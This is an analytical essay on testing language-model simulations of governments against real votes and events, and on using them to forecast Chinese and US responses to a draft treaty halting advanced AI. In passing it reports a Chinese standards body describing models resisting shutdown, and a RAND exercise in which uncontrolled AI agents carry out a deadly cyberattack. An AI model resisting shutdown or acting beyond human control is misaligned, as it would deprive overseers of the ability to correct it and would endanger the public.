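A model that drifts out of its assigned role falls back on its own defaults, so it helps to know how it votes when it has no role. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four models the texts of 5,555 contested UN General Assembly resolutions from 1946 to 2025 and told them to judge only the content. GPT-5 supported 97.3% of the resolutions, Gemini 88.5%, Claude Sonnet 77.8% and DeepSeek 37.8%.

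These totals distort any simple measure of agreement. Chupilkin scores matching votes as 1, an abstention against a yes or a no as 0.75, and a yes against a no as 0. GPT-5's average agreement with China since 2001 is 0.893, its highest with any permanent member. But China supported 84.8% of the resolutions over the whole period, and a program that always voted yes would score between 0.85 and 0.96 with such a country, depending on whether its other votes were mostly no or mostly abstentions. When Chupilkin used a method that gives more weight to the resolutions that divide countries, GPT-5 was closest to Russia. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compares four models with 200 delegations using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, and finds that agreement depends significantly on the model.

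One vote in Chupilkin's collection resembles an AI treaty proposal. In December 2024, the Assembly voted 128 to 50, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space. The resolution called for verifiable and legally binding agreements, and its preamble welcomed a draft treaty from China and Russia, which both voted yes. The United States voted no. All four models supported the resolution, as one might expect from a reader who favors peaceful space and verified arms control and ignores who proposed the treaty. This was not a forecasting error, because the models were not playing the United States, but a model that was playing it and fell back on this default would not have matched the recorded US vote.

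### The European Parliament

The best evidence that a persona prompt can beat the baseline comes from *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025). Its dataset contains 27,770 votes by 710 members on 47 proposals from 2024. The prompt gave the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, European group and national party. The model then read speeches for and against the proposal by representatives of the groups, in random order and without names, and either voted for it, voted against it or abstained.

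About 77% of the real votes were for, 17% were against and 6% were abstentions. Kreutner and colleagues score the models with a weighted F1, which they calculate for each kind of vote and then average according to how common each kind is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's predictions of a given kind of vote that were correct, and recall is the share of the real votes of that kind that it predicted. A program that always votes for a proposal has a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1 on votes in favor, so its F1 for those votes is 0.87. Its F1 for the other kinds of vote is zero, which gives it a weighted F1 of about 0.67. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 0.793, a little over a third of the way from that baseline to a perfect score. The test is fair because the researchers chose a model whose training data ended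 before the first of the votes.

The model almost never predicted an abstention, and it did best on the centre-left and progressive groups and worst on those at the edges of the Parliament. When it was given no role, it supported 43 of the 47 proposals, much as the social democrats and liberals did. It was therefore most accurate when it played politicians who voted as it did without a role. This matters for simulating Beijing, because a Chinese official's positions are probably far from the model's default. *Large Language Models in Politics and Democracy* (Aoki, 2024), a survey of the field, cites research that found a similar slant in simulations, which favoured English-speaking two-party democracies over multi-party systems and authoritarian states.

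Parliament is also easier to predict than a foreign government, because its members belong to parties that publish their positions. Members of the same group usually vote together, so the 27,770 votes amount to far fewer independent tests. Kreutner and colleagues found that national party was the strongest predictor of a vote. When they replaced the speeches with invented ones that argued the opposite, the score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. The model evidently relied much more on who was voting than on the arguments about the proposal.

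### Replaying the world wars

Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, had three models that newer ones have long since replaced play the countries at the outbreak of the two world wars and during China's Warring States period. Each country had a profile of its leadership, armed forces, resources, history, policy and public mood. An opening event, such as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, set the game going, and the countries could then wait, send messages, mobilise, form alliances, sign treaties or declare war. The researchers ran each scenario seven times and measured the overlap with history after six rounds. These are the results for the First World War:

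| Model | Alliances | War declarations | Mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78% | 55% | 92% |
| Claude 2 | 61% | 17% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | 43% | 8% | 78% |

The high mobilisation scores are weak evidence of accuracy, because a program that mobilised every country would also score well. It would score 88% in the First World War scenario, where all eight countries except the United States had mobilised by early August 1914, and 100% in the Warring States scenario, where all seven states mobilised. GPT-4's 55% on war declarations is better evidence, because only a few of the 28 possible pairs of countries went to war.

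A world war broke out in every run, as it did in 1914. But the great powers also confronted each other over Morocco in 1911 and over the Balkans in 1912 and 1913 without a general war. If the same set-up produced a world war from those crises too, its match with 1914 would be little evidence that it can distinguish crises that lead to war from those that don't.

A model can also match a recorded decision by remembering it rather than predicting it. Its training data includes thousands of accounts of how Britain responded to the invasion of Belgium, so it could repeat the answer without understanding how governments weigh alliances against risks. A high score on a famous event therefore shows only that the model knows what happened. Planners want a model that understands how governments weigh these things, because it can't recall a response to a proposal that no government has yet seen.

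Hua and colleagues tried to keep the models from recalling history by disguising the countries' names and altering some facts. When they restored the names and told the models to replicate history, all three scored 97% on alliances, including GPT-3.5, which had scored 43% on the disguised version, so the models clearly knew the history. In another experiment, they trained GPT-3.5 on 108 examples of an alternative history in which the war never happened. It still produced a world war every time, which the researchers took as a sign that the simulation may not depend on training data. But GPT-3.5 had already been starting senseless wars before the extra training, such as one between France and the United States, so it may have gone to war regardless of that training.

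### Arms control and technology talks

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test comparing a simulated China or United States with that country's recorded conduct in arms-control or technology talks. The arms-control scenarios in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* measure which options the models prefer, and the trade game by Kong and colleagues scores economic results, so neither tests whether a model behaves like any real government.

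Researchers have tested votes because votes are public, while most of the bargaining before them is not. In *Large Language Model Multi Agent Systems*, Arnold, Cross and colleagues note that the minutes of such negotiations typically stay closed for long periods, for example 25 years. They propose simulating European Parliament committees, which stream their meetings, with agents turning an opening text into a final one over several rounds of negotiation and voting.

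The same design would work for a treaty. The researcher would give the model the opening draft and each party's stated position, then compare the model's text with the signed treaty, article by article. The majority baseline here is a program that returns the opening draft unchanged. It would get every untouched article right, so only the articles that changed would test the model. However, if a negotiation is old enough for its minutes to be public, the signed treaty may already be in the model's training data.

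### Virtual presidents and prime ministers

The CIA spent two years developing a chatbot that lets its analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. The agency has long had teams that profile leaders from secret and public information to predict their behaviour, and the chatbot now helps with that work.

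The CIA may have checked its virtual leaders against real events, but it has published no results showing how accurate they are. Nover, writing for the news site GZERO, quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, praising how quickly and cheaply it put the tool into use, which is not evidence that the tool's answers are right. Press reports have described Chinese military researchers using AI to model opponents, and no accuracy figures for that work appear to be public either.

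A year earlier, officials had insisted that generative AI would never replace analysts, and Mulchandani had said that analysts must be able to establish with certainty where information comes from (Fortune, 2024). A virtual leader has trouble meeting that standard, because its answer can blend an intercepted conversation, a newspaper profile and the model's own guess into one confident sentence. The agency's leadership has since put more weight on speed, with Director John Ratcliffe arguing that the CIA can't wait for a risk-free approach to new technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*).

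### What a leader's speeches leave out

Outsiders who build a virtual leader have to rely mostly on speeches, interviews and biographies. Speeches show which aims a leader returns to year after year, which terms he treats as insulting, and when a familiar phrase disappears, a change that China specialists watch for closely. They don't reveal the terms he would settle for, since a negotiator who announced those would get nothing better. Staff write many speeches and ministries clear them, so a model trained on them may learn the habits of an office more than those of a person.

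Liang and colleagues' results suggest that a model can imitate a speaker well but predict decisions poorly. They also had models write the statement a delegate would make after a vote, given the result and any earlier speeches. Statements from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, tied for the closest match in meaning to what delegates had said. But Qwen identified only 19% of the drafts that failed, while GPT-4o identified 66%.

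More biographical detail may not help much. When Kreutner and colleagues replaced their short list of attributes with a summary of each member's Wikipedia article, the larger Llama model's score fell slightly, from 0.793 to 0.779. But members of parliament are much less powerful than presidents, and personality may matter for a leader who dominates a government.

Even a perfect simulation of a leader would leave out the rest of the state. President Clinton championed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and signed it in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. A simulation that perfectly matched Clinton's answers would have forecast American ratification. Chinese leaders face no such vote, but they too depend on ministries, armed forces and security agencies to advise them and carry out their orders, and a chatbot built from a leader's words does not simulate these institutions.

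An agency could test a virtual leader by recording its forecasts before the outcomes are known. Suppose the agency asks 100 questions about whether the real leader will change a policy, and the leader keeps the existing policy in 85 of them. For each question, the agency squares the difference between the forecast probability of a change and the outcome (1 if the policy changed, 0 if it didn't), then averages the results. A lower score is better. Forecasting a 15% chance of change every time would score 0.13, so the virtual leader is worth consulting for forecasts only if it scores lower than that.

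### How far this evidence goes

Most of this evidence bears on the third of the four tests of credibility, agreement with what governments did. Simulated members of the European Parliament pass a modest version of this test, beating the majority baseline on votes the model could not have read about. Simulated governments in the Security Council come closer to failing. They recognise some contested votes, but GPT-4o recognised fewer when it could not have seen the outcome, and the models that Choi and colleagues tested made Western powers too agreeable. There are no published results for simulated leaders.

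The easiest test is sounding right to experts, and many of these models would probably pass it, as the delegates' statements suggest. Agreement with human players is a separate test, which Solopova and colleagues ran with students. The hardest test is whether a model's answer changes correctly when the proposal changes, and none of these studies ran it. The European result is discouraging here, because a model that forecasts mainly from the voter's party may give much the same answer to a good draft and a bad one.

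Security Council votes could be used for that test. On 22 March 2024, Russia and China vetoed an American draft on a ceasefire in Gaza. Three days later, both voted for a different ceasefire draft, and the United States abstained. A model that forecasts from the subject and the names of the countries would predict the same votes on both drafts. Researchers could collect such pairs from after a model's training cutoff and count how often the model's vote changed when the real one did. There would be few pairs, and the drafts in each would differ in sponsor and timing as well as wording, so even a good score would leave some doubt about whether the model had responded to the terms.

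## Predicting responses to an AI treaty that has no precedent

Researchers can compare a simulated China's votes on the two Gaza ceasefire drafts with the real China's votes. No government has ever accepted, refused or broken a verified halt to advanced AI, so they can't run the same check on the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. A model playing China has to extrapolate its reply from other disputes, mostly over nuclear weapons, trade and computer chips.

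Some of the players would be new too. Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors approve training runs on site, which no inspectorate has ever done. AI race scenarios often include a nationalised project, in which a state takes over its leading AI companies, and no state has publicly done so. A model asked to play the inspectorate will probably imitate the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, because its training data contains more about that agency than about any other inspectorate. Its answers may therefore sound expert but draw on knowledge of nuclear inspections rather than AI training runs.

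### What the older disputes leave out

Nuclear arms control has the longest record of verified limits between rivals. But the United States and the Soviet Union were limiting weapons they already had and whose effects they knew. The draft agreement would require governments to give up something nobody has built, because of a danger many officials doubt. China has also never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal, so a model that predicts China's response from the nuclear record is relying mostly on evidence about Moscow.

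Trade talks are a better guide than nuclear arms talks to who would negotiate an AI treaty. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry announced in September 2026 that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during their regular trade consultations. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. A simulation designer who reasoned from nuclear history would have staffed the Chinese team with generals and arms-control diplomats. Trade is a poor guide to the stakes, though. A government can restore a tariff within days, but a government that stops developing AI for two years and then finds that its rival carried on may never catch up.

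The draft's main penalty is that states outside the agreement lose access to AI chips, and the chip dispute gives mixed evidence about how China would respond to it. Washington first restricted advanced chips for China in 2022. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that the latest controls, which also stop Chinese companies from renting high-end chips in third countries, have slowed some Chinese models, so a threat to cut off chips should matter to China. But Alibaba says it is training its next flagship model on its own chips, and Bessent has said that Chinese buyers order few of the Nvidia H200 chips they can still get under licence, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If the Chinese government expects China to make its own chips, it has less to fear from the penalty, though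 Bessent also thinks China is probably many years behind.

A planner can find out which of these disputes a simulated China is drawing on by running the draft agreement with separate briefings, one covering only the nuclear talks, one only the trade talks and one only chips. If the simulated China accepts 20% of the time after the nuclear briefing and 70% after the trade briefing, its reply depends on the analogy. Somebody then has to argue about which analogy fits, and the model can't settle that question.

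### Opposite Chinas from the same record

Even evidence about AI diplomacy supports opposite predictions. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from MIRI, the institute that published the draft agreement, collects statements in which Chinese officials and scientists ask for cooperation. Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that countries must keep improving their measures against loss of control over AI. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. In September 2026 TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards, wrote about AI that improves itself and described industry reports of models resisting shutdown. Yi Zeng, a leading scientist at China's AI safety institute, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in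 giant AI experiments.

If a planner put these statements in the briefing, the model would probably play a China that fears losing control of AI and wants binding rules. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) would produce a very different China. Dodge and Hochberg agree that Beijing wants AI arms control, but they argue that one reason is that it intends to cheat, because American courts enforce treaties at home while the Communist Party can ensure that nobody in China obeys. The other reason they give is that Beijing knows it trails in AI models and hardware, so any rule that slows everyone else helps it. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and with Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. In their view, the World AI Cooperation Organization that China proposed in 2025 is a way for Beijing to write the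 rules.

Neither source is neutral. MIRI wants a treaty and chose statements that make one look possible. Only Yi Zeng and the letter's other signatories asked anyone to stop, and none of the government statements offers to cap computing power or accept foreign inspectors. Several refer to the United Nations, while the draft starts with a two-member council. The statements are good evidence that senior Chinese officials publicly say AI could escape human control, but we can learn little from them about what Beijing would give up to prevent it.

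Dodge and Hochberg make a stronger claim on thinner evidence. Their evidence for an intention to cheat is China's record on trade agreements and the conduct of two other countries. Their argument also doesn't need the claim, because a country that is behind gains from a freeze even if it complies fully. They hold that nobody can verify limits on AI because the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing message, with nothing for an inspector to see. That is a good argument against inspecting how people use AI, but the draft agreement limits training runs and tracks chips. Dodge and Hochberg themselves name chip-making tools and advanced packaging as points where a state can hold a rival back.

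According to a footnote in their article, Claude 4.7 wrote most of the middle section, including the passages on verification and on China's proposed organisation, after one of the authors had worked out the ideas in conversation with it. The earlier passage on cheating is apparently the authors' own. If a planner gives the article to a Claude model as a briefing and the simulated government finds the argument convincing, the model is partly agreeing with text that a related model wrote.

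Both readings predict that China would sign, so a simulated signature can't show which is right. Remarks by Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December 2026 suggest a third possibility. According to the Turkish news report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, published by DonanımHaber, they rejected calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for more cautious development. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said that development comes first and that restrictions should cover only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, recommended safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Xue Lan, whom MIRI lists among the worried scientists, said that AI had already begun to improve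 itself, but he too preferred focusing on how models behave to slowing development. The experts were open to cooperating with the United States on safety. None of them speaks for the government, but their position is hard to reconcile with a ban on large training runs.

The three readings come apart on the details of the draft agreement. The answers below are inferences from each reading, and no source gives them in this form:

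| Question | China that fears losing control | China that signs to slow its rival | China that puts development first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it sign? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it admit American inspectors? | Yes, after bargaining over military sites | On paper, with delays and undeclared sites | No |
| Does it want faster detection of violations? | Yes, for both sides | Only in the United States | It prefers reports of incidents |
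| Does it keep to the limit once it has caught up? | Yes | No | It never accepted one |

A planner learns more from the rows on inspectors and detection than from whether a country signs. Even if China sincerely feared the technology, it might refuse American inspectors to protect military secrets, so a refusal alone wouldn't prove bad faith. In that case, it would probably offer a substitute, such as cameras or inspectors from a third country.

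The US government is no easier to simulate. Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that his government opposes anything that would "control or stifle" AI, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. After the summit, he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (The Epoch Times, 2026). A persona prompt that quoted only one of these remarks would largely determine how the simulated president answered.

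### What people do when they play the AI race

People played AI race games before language models did, and those games are the nearest existing substitute for a precedent. The best documented is *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise in which players act as the United States, China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total.

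Players usually cooperated only when a government imposed cooperation, by nationalising its companies or forming a partnership with them. Players representing China found it easier to nationalise companies, while those representing the United States found it easier to form partnerships. Even after agreeing to slow down and work on safety, players struggled to trust one another and often deceived each other. They stole model weights or research secrets in nearly all the games. The race often split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side used military force to stop the winning side from deploying its system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that an agreement between rival states has to guarantee that both democratic and non-democratic governments will survive as they are. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues concentrates on chips and training runs,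 but Beijing might also ask for a guarantee of this kind.

These findings are what three facilitators recalled in structured interviews with an independent interviewer. They are not counts, so we don't know in what share of the 43 games a pause held. The designers also built the game partly to teach players about catastrophic risk, and its rules put players in a race from the start. Frequent theft may reflect the game's cards and dice as much as how states behave.

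The facilitators also noticed that American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other. This matters for any simulation of governments, because people who struggle to play the other party in their own country are unlikely to play China's Politburo well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that players representing China pursued safety more consistently and rationally than players representing the United States, whose elections kept interrupting them. This could reflect a real advantage of one-party rule, or it could equally reflect how people at Western universities imagine one-party rule, without its factions and purges.

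RAND, an American research organisation, avoids the problem by having nobody play China. In its *Day After AGI* exercises, ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which a cyberattack takes over vehicles, robots and water systems and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts.

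The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they treated it as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible.

RAND's exercise gives planners one of the few ways to test whether a model's responses to an AI crisis shift in the right direction. A model playing the same American officials should move from confrontation to cooperation when the culprit changes from Beijing to a rogue AI. A model that recommends "dialogue and deterrence" in every case fails the test. The exercise is weaker evidence of how the current administration would respond, because RAND told players that they need not imitate any past or present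 holder of their post.

In another RAND scenario, described by Girven, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have reached it already. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players' advice also depended on how long they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, fast enough to bypass normal government procedures. China's decision was scripted, so the exercise shows how Americans react to a Chinese sprint but not whether China would start one.

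RAND is running more simulations. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants on a pandemic that begins with an AI-generated virus, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* puts the total at hundreds of simulations. More runs of this kind will improve the evidence about Washington, but not about Beijing. An exercise recommended by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, may have the same gap, because it would cover when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

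The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has also run exercises in which players attempted a pause. One pause led by the United States held, and one led by China failed. The difference might reflect how the two governments would behave, since American companies lead the race and an American pause removes the front runner. It might also reflect who the players were, since mostly Western players would find it easy to imagine trusting a pause that Washington had proposed. A language model whose training data about China is mostly in English may produce the same result.

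### Models that show their numbers

A formal model, such as Gan's model of a pause, can't imitate how the Chinese government would talk, but its assumptions are explicit. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a single round, the two countries end up sabotaging each other, even though mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Later versions of the model add repeated rounds, weapons that a breakthrough might produce, and pre-emptive strikes.

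A small example with invented numbers shows why repetition and inspection matter. Each year a country pauses or races, and receives:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 5 | 1 |

In a single year, racing pays more in both columns. Now suppose the game goes on, and that a country which catches its rival racing will race for ever after. Let δ be the value a government places on a payment next year compared with the same payment now, and let k be the number of years a secret violation stays hidden. Pausing for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 a year for k years and 1 a year after that, which is worth (5 − 4δᵏ)/(1 − δ). The pause holds if:

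3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, which means δᵏ ≥ 0.5

If inspectors find a violation within a year, the pause can hold even if a government values next year's payoff at only half of this year's (δ = 0.5). The minimum δ rises to 0.79 if they need three years and 0.87 if they need five. RAND's addition of decisive weapons matters so much because when a secret run can win the race outright, no later year is left in which to punish it, and no value of δ can sustain the pause.

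Fear of the technology changes the game. Suppose a government counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and believes that racing alone would cause one with a probability above 2%. Racing against a paused rival is then worth less than 3, the payoff for a joint pause, so the government prefers to pause even if the game lasts one year. But if the rival races anyway, the danger exists whether or not the government joins, and joining may still look better than falling behind. A joint pause and a joint race can then both be stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. MIRI disagrees with Dodge and Hochberg partly about which of these games Beijing thinks it is playing.

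The analyst still has to guess China's real numbers, but a critic can see the 5 or the 2% and dispute it. In a simulated government, the same quantities are implicit in the training corpus and the persona prompt, and nobody can read them off. The planner can still use the formal model to check whether the simulation responds in the right direction. Faster detection should make a simulated China more willing to sign, and so should a stronger belief in the danger. If acceptance is the same whether inspectors would need one year or five to find a hidden cluster, the simulation doesn't account for detection time, which matters in any version of the game. A China that planned to cheat would prefer slower detection, so this test can also show whether the model is playing that kind of China.

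### What a simulated acceptance is worth

Suppose the planner puts the chance that China would accept the draft agreement at 30%, and the simulated China then accepts it. How far the planner's estimate should move depends on how often the model accepts when the real China would accept, and how often it accepts when the real China would refuse. If those rates are 60% and 40%, the estimate should rise to about 39%.

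Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds like this one, China would accept the treaty in 300 and refuse it in 700. The simulated China accepts in 180 of the 300 (60%) and in 280 of the 700 (40%), a total of 460. The real China accepts in 180 of those 460 worlds, or 39%. A simulated acceptance therefore raises the planner's estimate from 30% to 39%, and a simulated refusal lowers it to 22%.

The ratio of the two rates does all the work. With different rates, a simulated "accept" gives:

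| Model says "accept" when China would accept | Model says "accept" when China would refuse | Planner's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 39% |
| 80% | 20% | 63% |
| 90% | 85% | 31% |
| 60% | 60% | 30% |

The third row describes a model that recommends cooperation to nearly everyone. It correctly predicts nine in ten true acceptances, but its predictions add almost no information.

Repeating the run doesn't help, because every run shares the same mistakes about China. A planner who treated ten runs in which China accepts as independent evidence would multiply the odds of acceptance by 1.5 (60% ÷ 40%) ten times and reach a probability of 96%.

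The planner has no way to measure the 60% and the 40%. Estimating them would require a set of verified halts to AI that China had accepted and another that it had refused, and neither exists. Older disputes could stand in for them. Suppose a researcher found twenty comparable proposals on arms, trade and technology, of which China accepted ten and refused ten, and the model predicted "accept" for six of the accepted proposals and four of the refused ones. These rates match the example, but with so few cases the 95% interval for their ratio runs from about 0.6 to 3.7. The new estimate could then lie anywhere between 21% and 62%, so the planner wouldn't know whether a simulated "accept" should raise or lower the starting figure. The interval also assumes that the model wasn't trained on accounts of the twenty outcomes, which is hard to ensure in any test on past conduct, and that a model's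 skill on tariffs carries over to superintelligence.

The 30% starting estimate is also a judgement. Someone persuaded by Gao Wen might start at 5%, and a simulated "accept" at the rates above would raise that to 7%. Unless the model's predictions are much more accurate than anyone has shown, the simulation will only slightly reduce a disagreement between two planners about China.

### Predictions written down in advance

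Planners can test a simulation on the talks that now exist, though not on the treaty itself. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts produced by the September 2026 agreement. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, with its next exchange "by November". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and put the exchange "in November". Both promised a channel for reporting AI incidents. Planners can test a simulation on even this small difference, because a model that writes one joint statement with one name for the technology has failed to predict how the two governments handled it.

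Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two governments also scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. As of early December, there appears to be no public account of whether it took place or what it produced.

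A planner could have written the following questions down on 27 September, with a probability next to each:

| Question | Public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Will the governments hold another AI dialogue by 30 November? | Set for 27 November; outcome unreported |
| Will a joint written text limit military uses of AI? | No |
| Will either government say who staffs the incident channel? | Not by 17 November |
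| Will either government propose a limit on training runs in the talks? | No public account mentions one |
| Will Washington tighten its chip controls during the talks? | Yes |

The result of the question on military AI depends heavily on its wording. If the planner had asked whether the leaders would agree on human control of military AI, Bessent's interview would count as a yes. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems. A simulated China that refused to put such a limit in writing would have been right, but would have been scored as wrong on that question. The planner therefore has to name in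 advance the documents that will settle each question, preferably one from each government.

Unclear arrangements also make predictions hard to check. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would run the incident channel or what would follow an alert. A useful prediction needs to be specific enough for anybody to check, such as "by 31 March, both governments will name the office that receives alerts" rather than "the channel will work."

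Predictions from a simulation should also be compared with those from simple rules. A program that answered "no" to every question in the table would have got three right and one wrong, with one still open. The Shenzhen result wasn't much of a surprise either. Xi and Joe Biden had agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and a forecaster who expected the leaders to repeat and slightly widen their last agreement would have come close. A simulation is worth running only if it does better than rules this simple, and better than a specialist on China who answers the same questions in an hour. Ten questions are too few to establish that, because a simulation that is only as good as the specialist will still do better on at least eight of them about one time in twenty.

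The planner should save the exact model, prompt and briefing along with the probabilities before the event. Running an older model, whose training ended before September 2026, on the November meeting now would be a weaker test. The model wouldn't know the outcome, but the person writing the briefing would, and one sentence about Beijing's interest in military safeguards is enough to steer the model towards it. The next chance to make predictions in advance is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again.

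In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the US-China dialogue on AI should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. A planner could also ask whether the two governments will publish a shared list of such requirements within a year, and whether it will bind companies in both countries.

So far these events have required little of the governments. A China that fears losing control of AI, one that wants to slow its rival and one that puts development first would all attend a dialogue and praise human control, so a perfect score on such questions wouldn't show which of them the model ought to play. Questions about steps that require real sacrifice would be more informative. Suppose that a China that feared the technology had a 40% chance of reporting a serious incident with one of its own models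 within a year, and that a China that meant to cheat had a 10% chance. A report would multiply the odds that China was fearful rather than planning to cheat by four. A year without a report would multiply them by two-thirds (60% ÷ 90%), which is weaker evidence because there might have been nothing to report.

Steps closer to the draft agreement would be more informative still, such as exchanging test results on unreleased models, registering large chip clusters, or letting a foreign inspector into one civilian data centre. A planner can ask the model playing China about each of these now and record the answers. Neither government may ever propose some of these steps, which would leave the predictions about them untested. Beijing may also do something that isn't on the list. It has already proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that are trained with sensitive data and capable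 of hacking.
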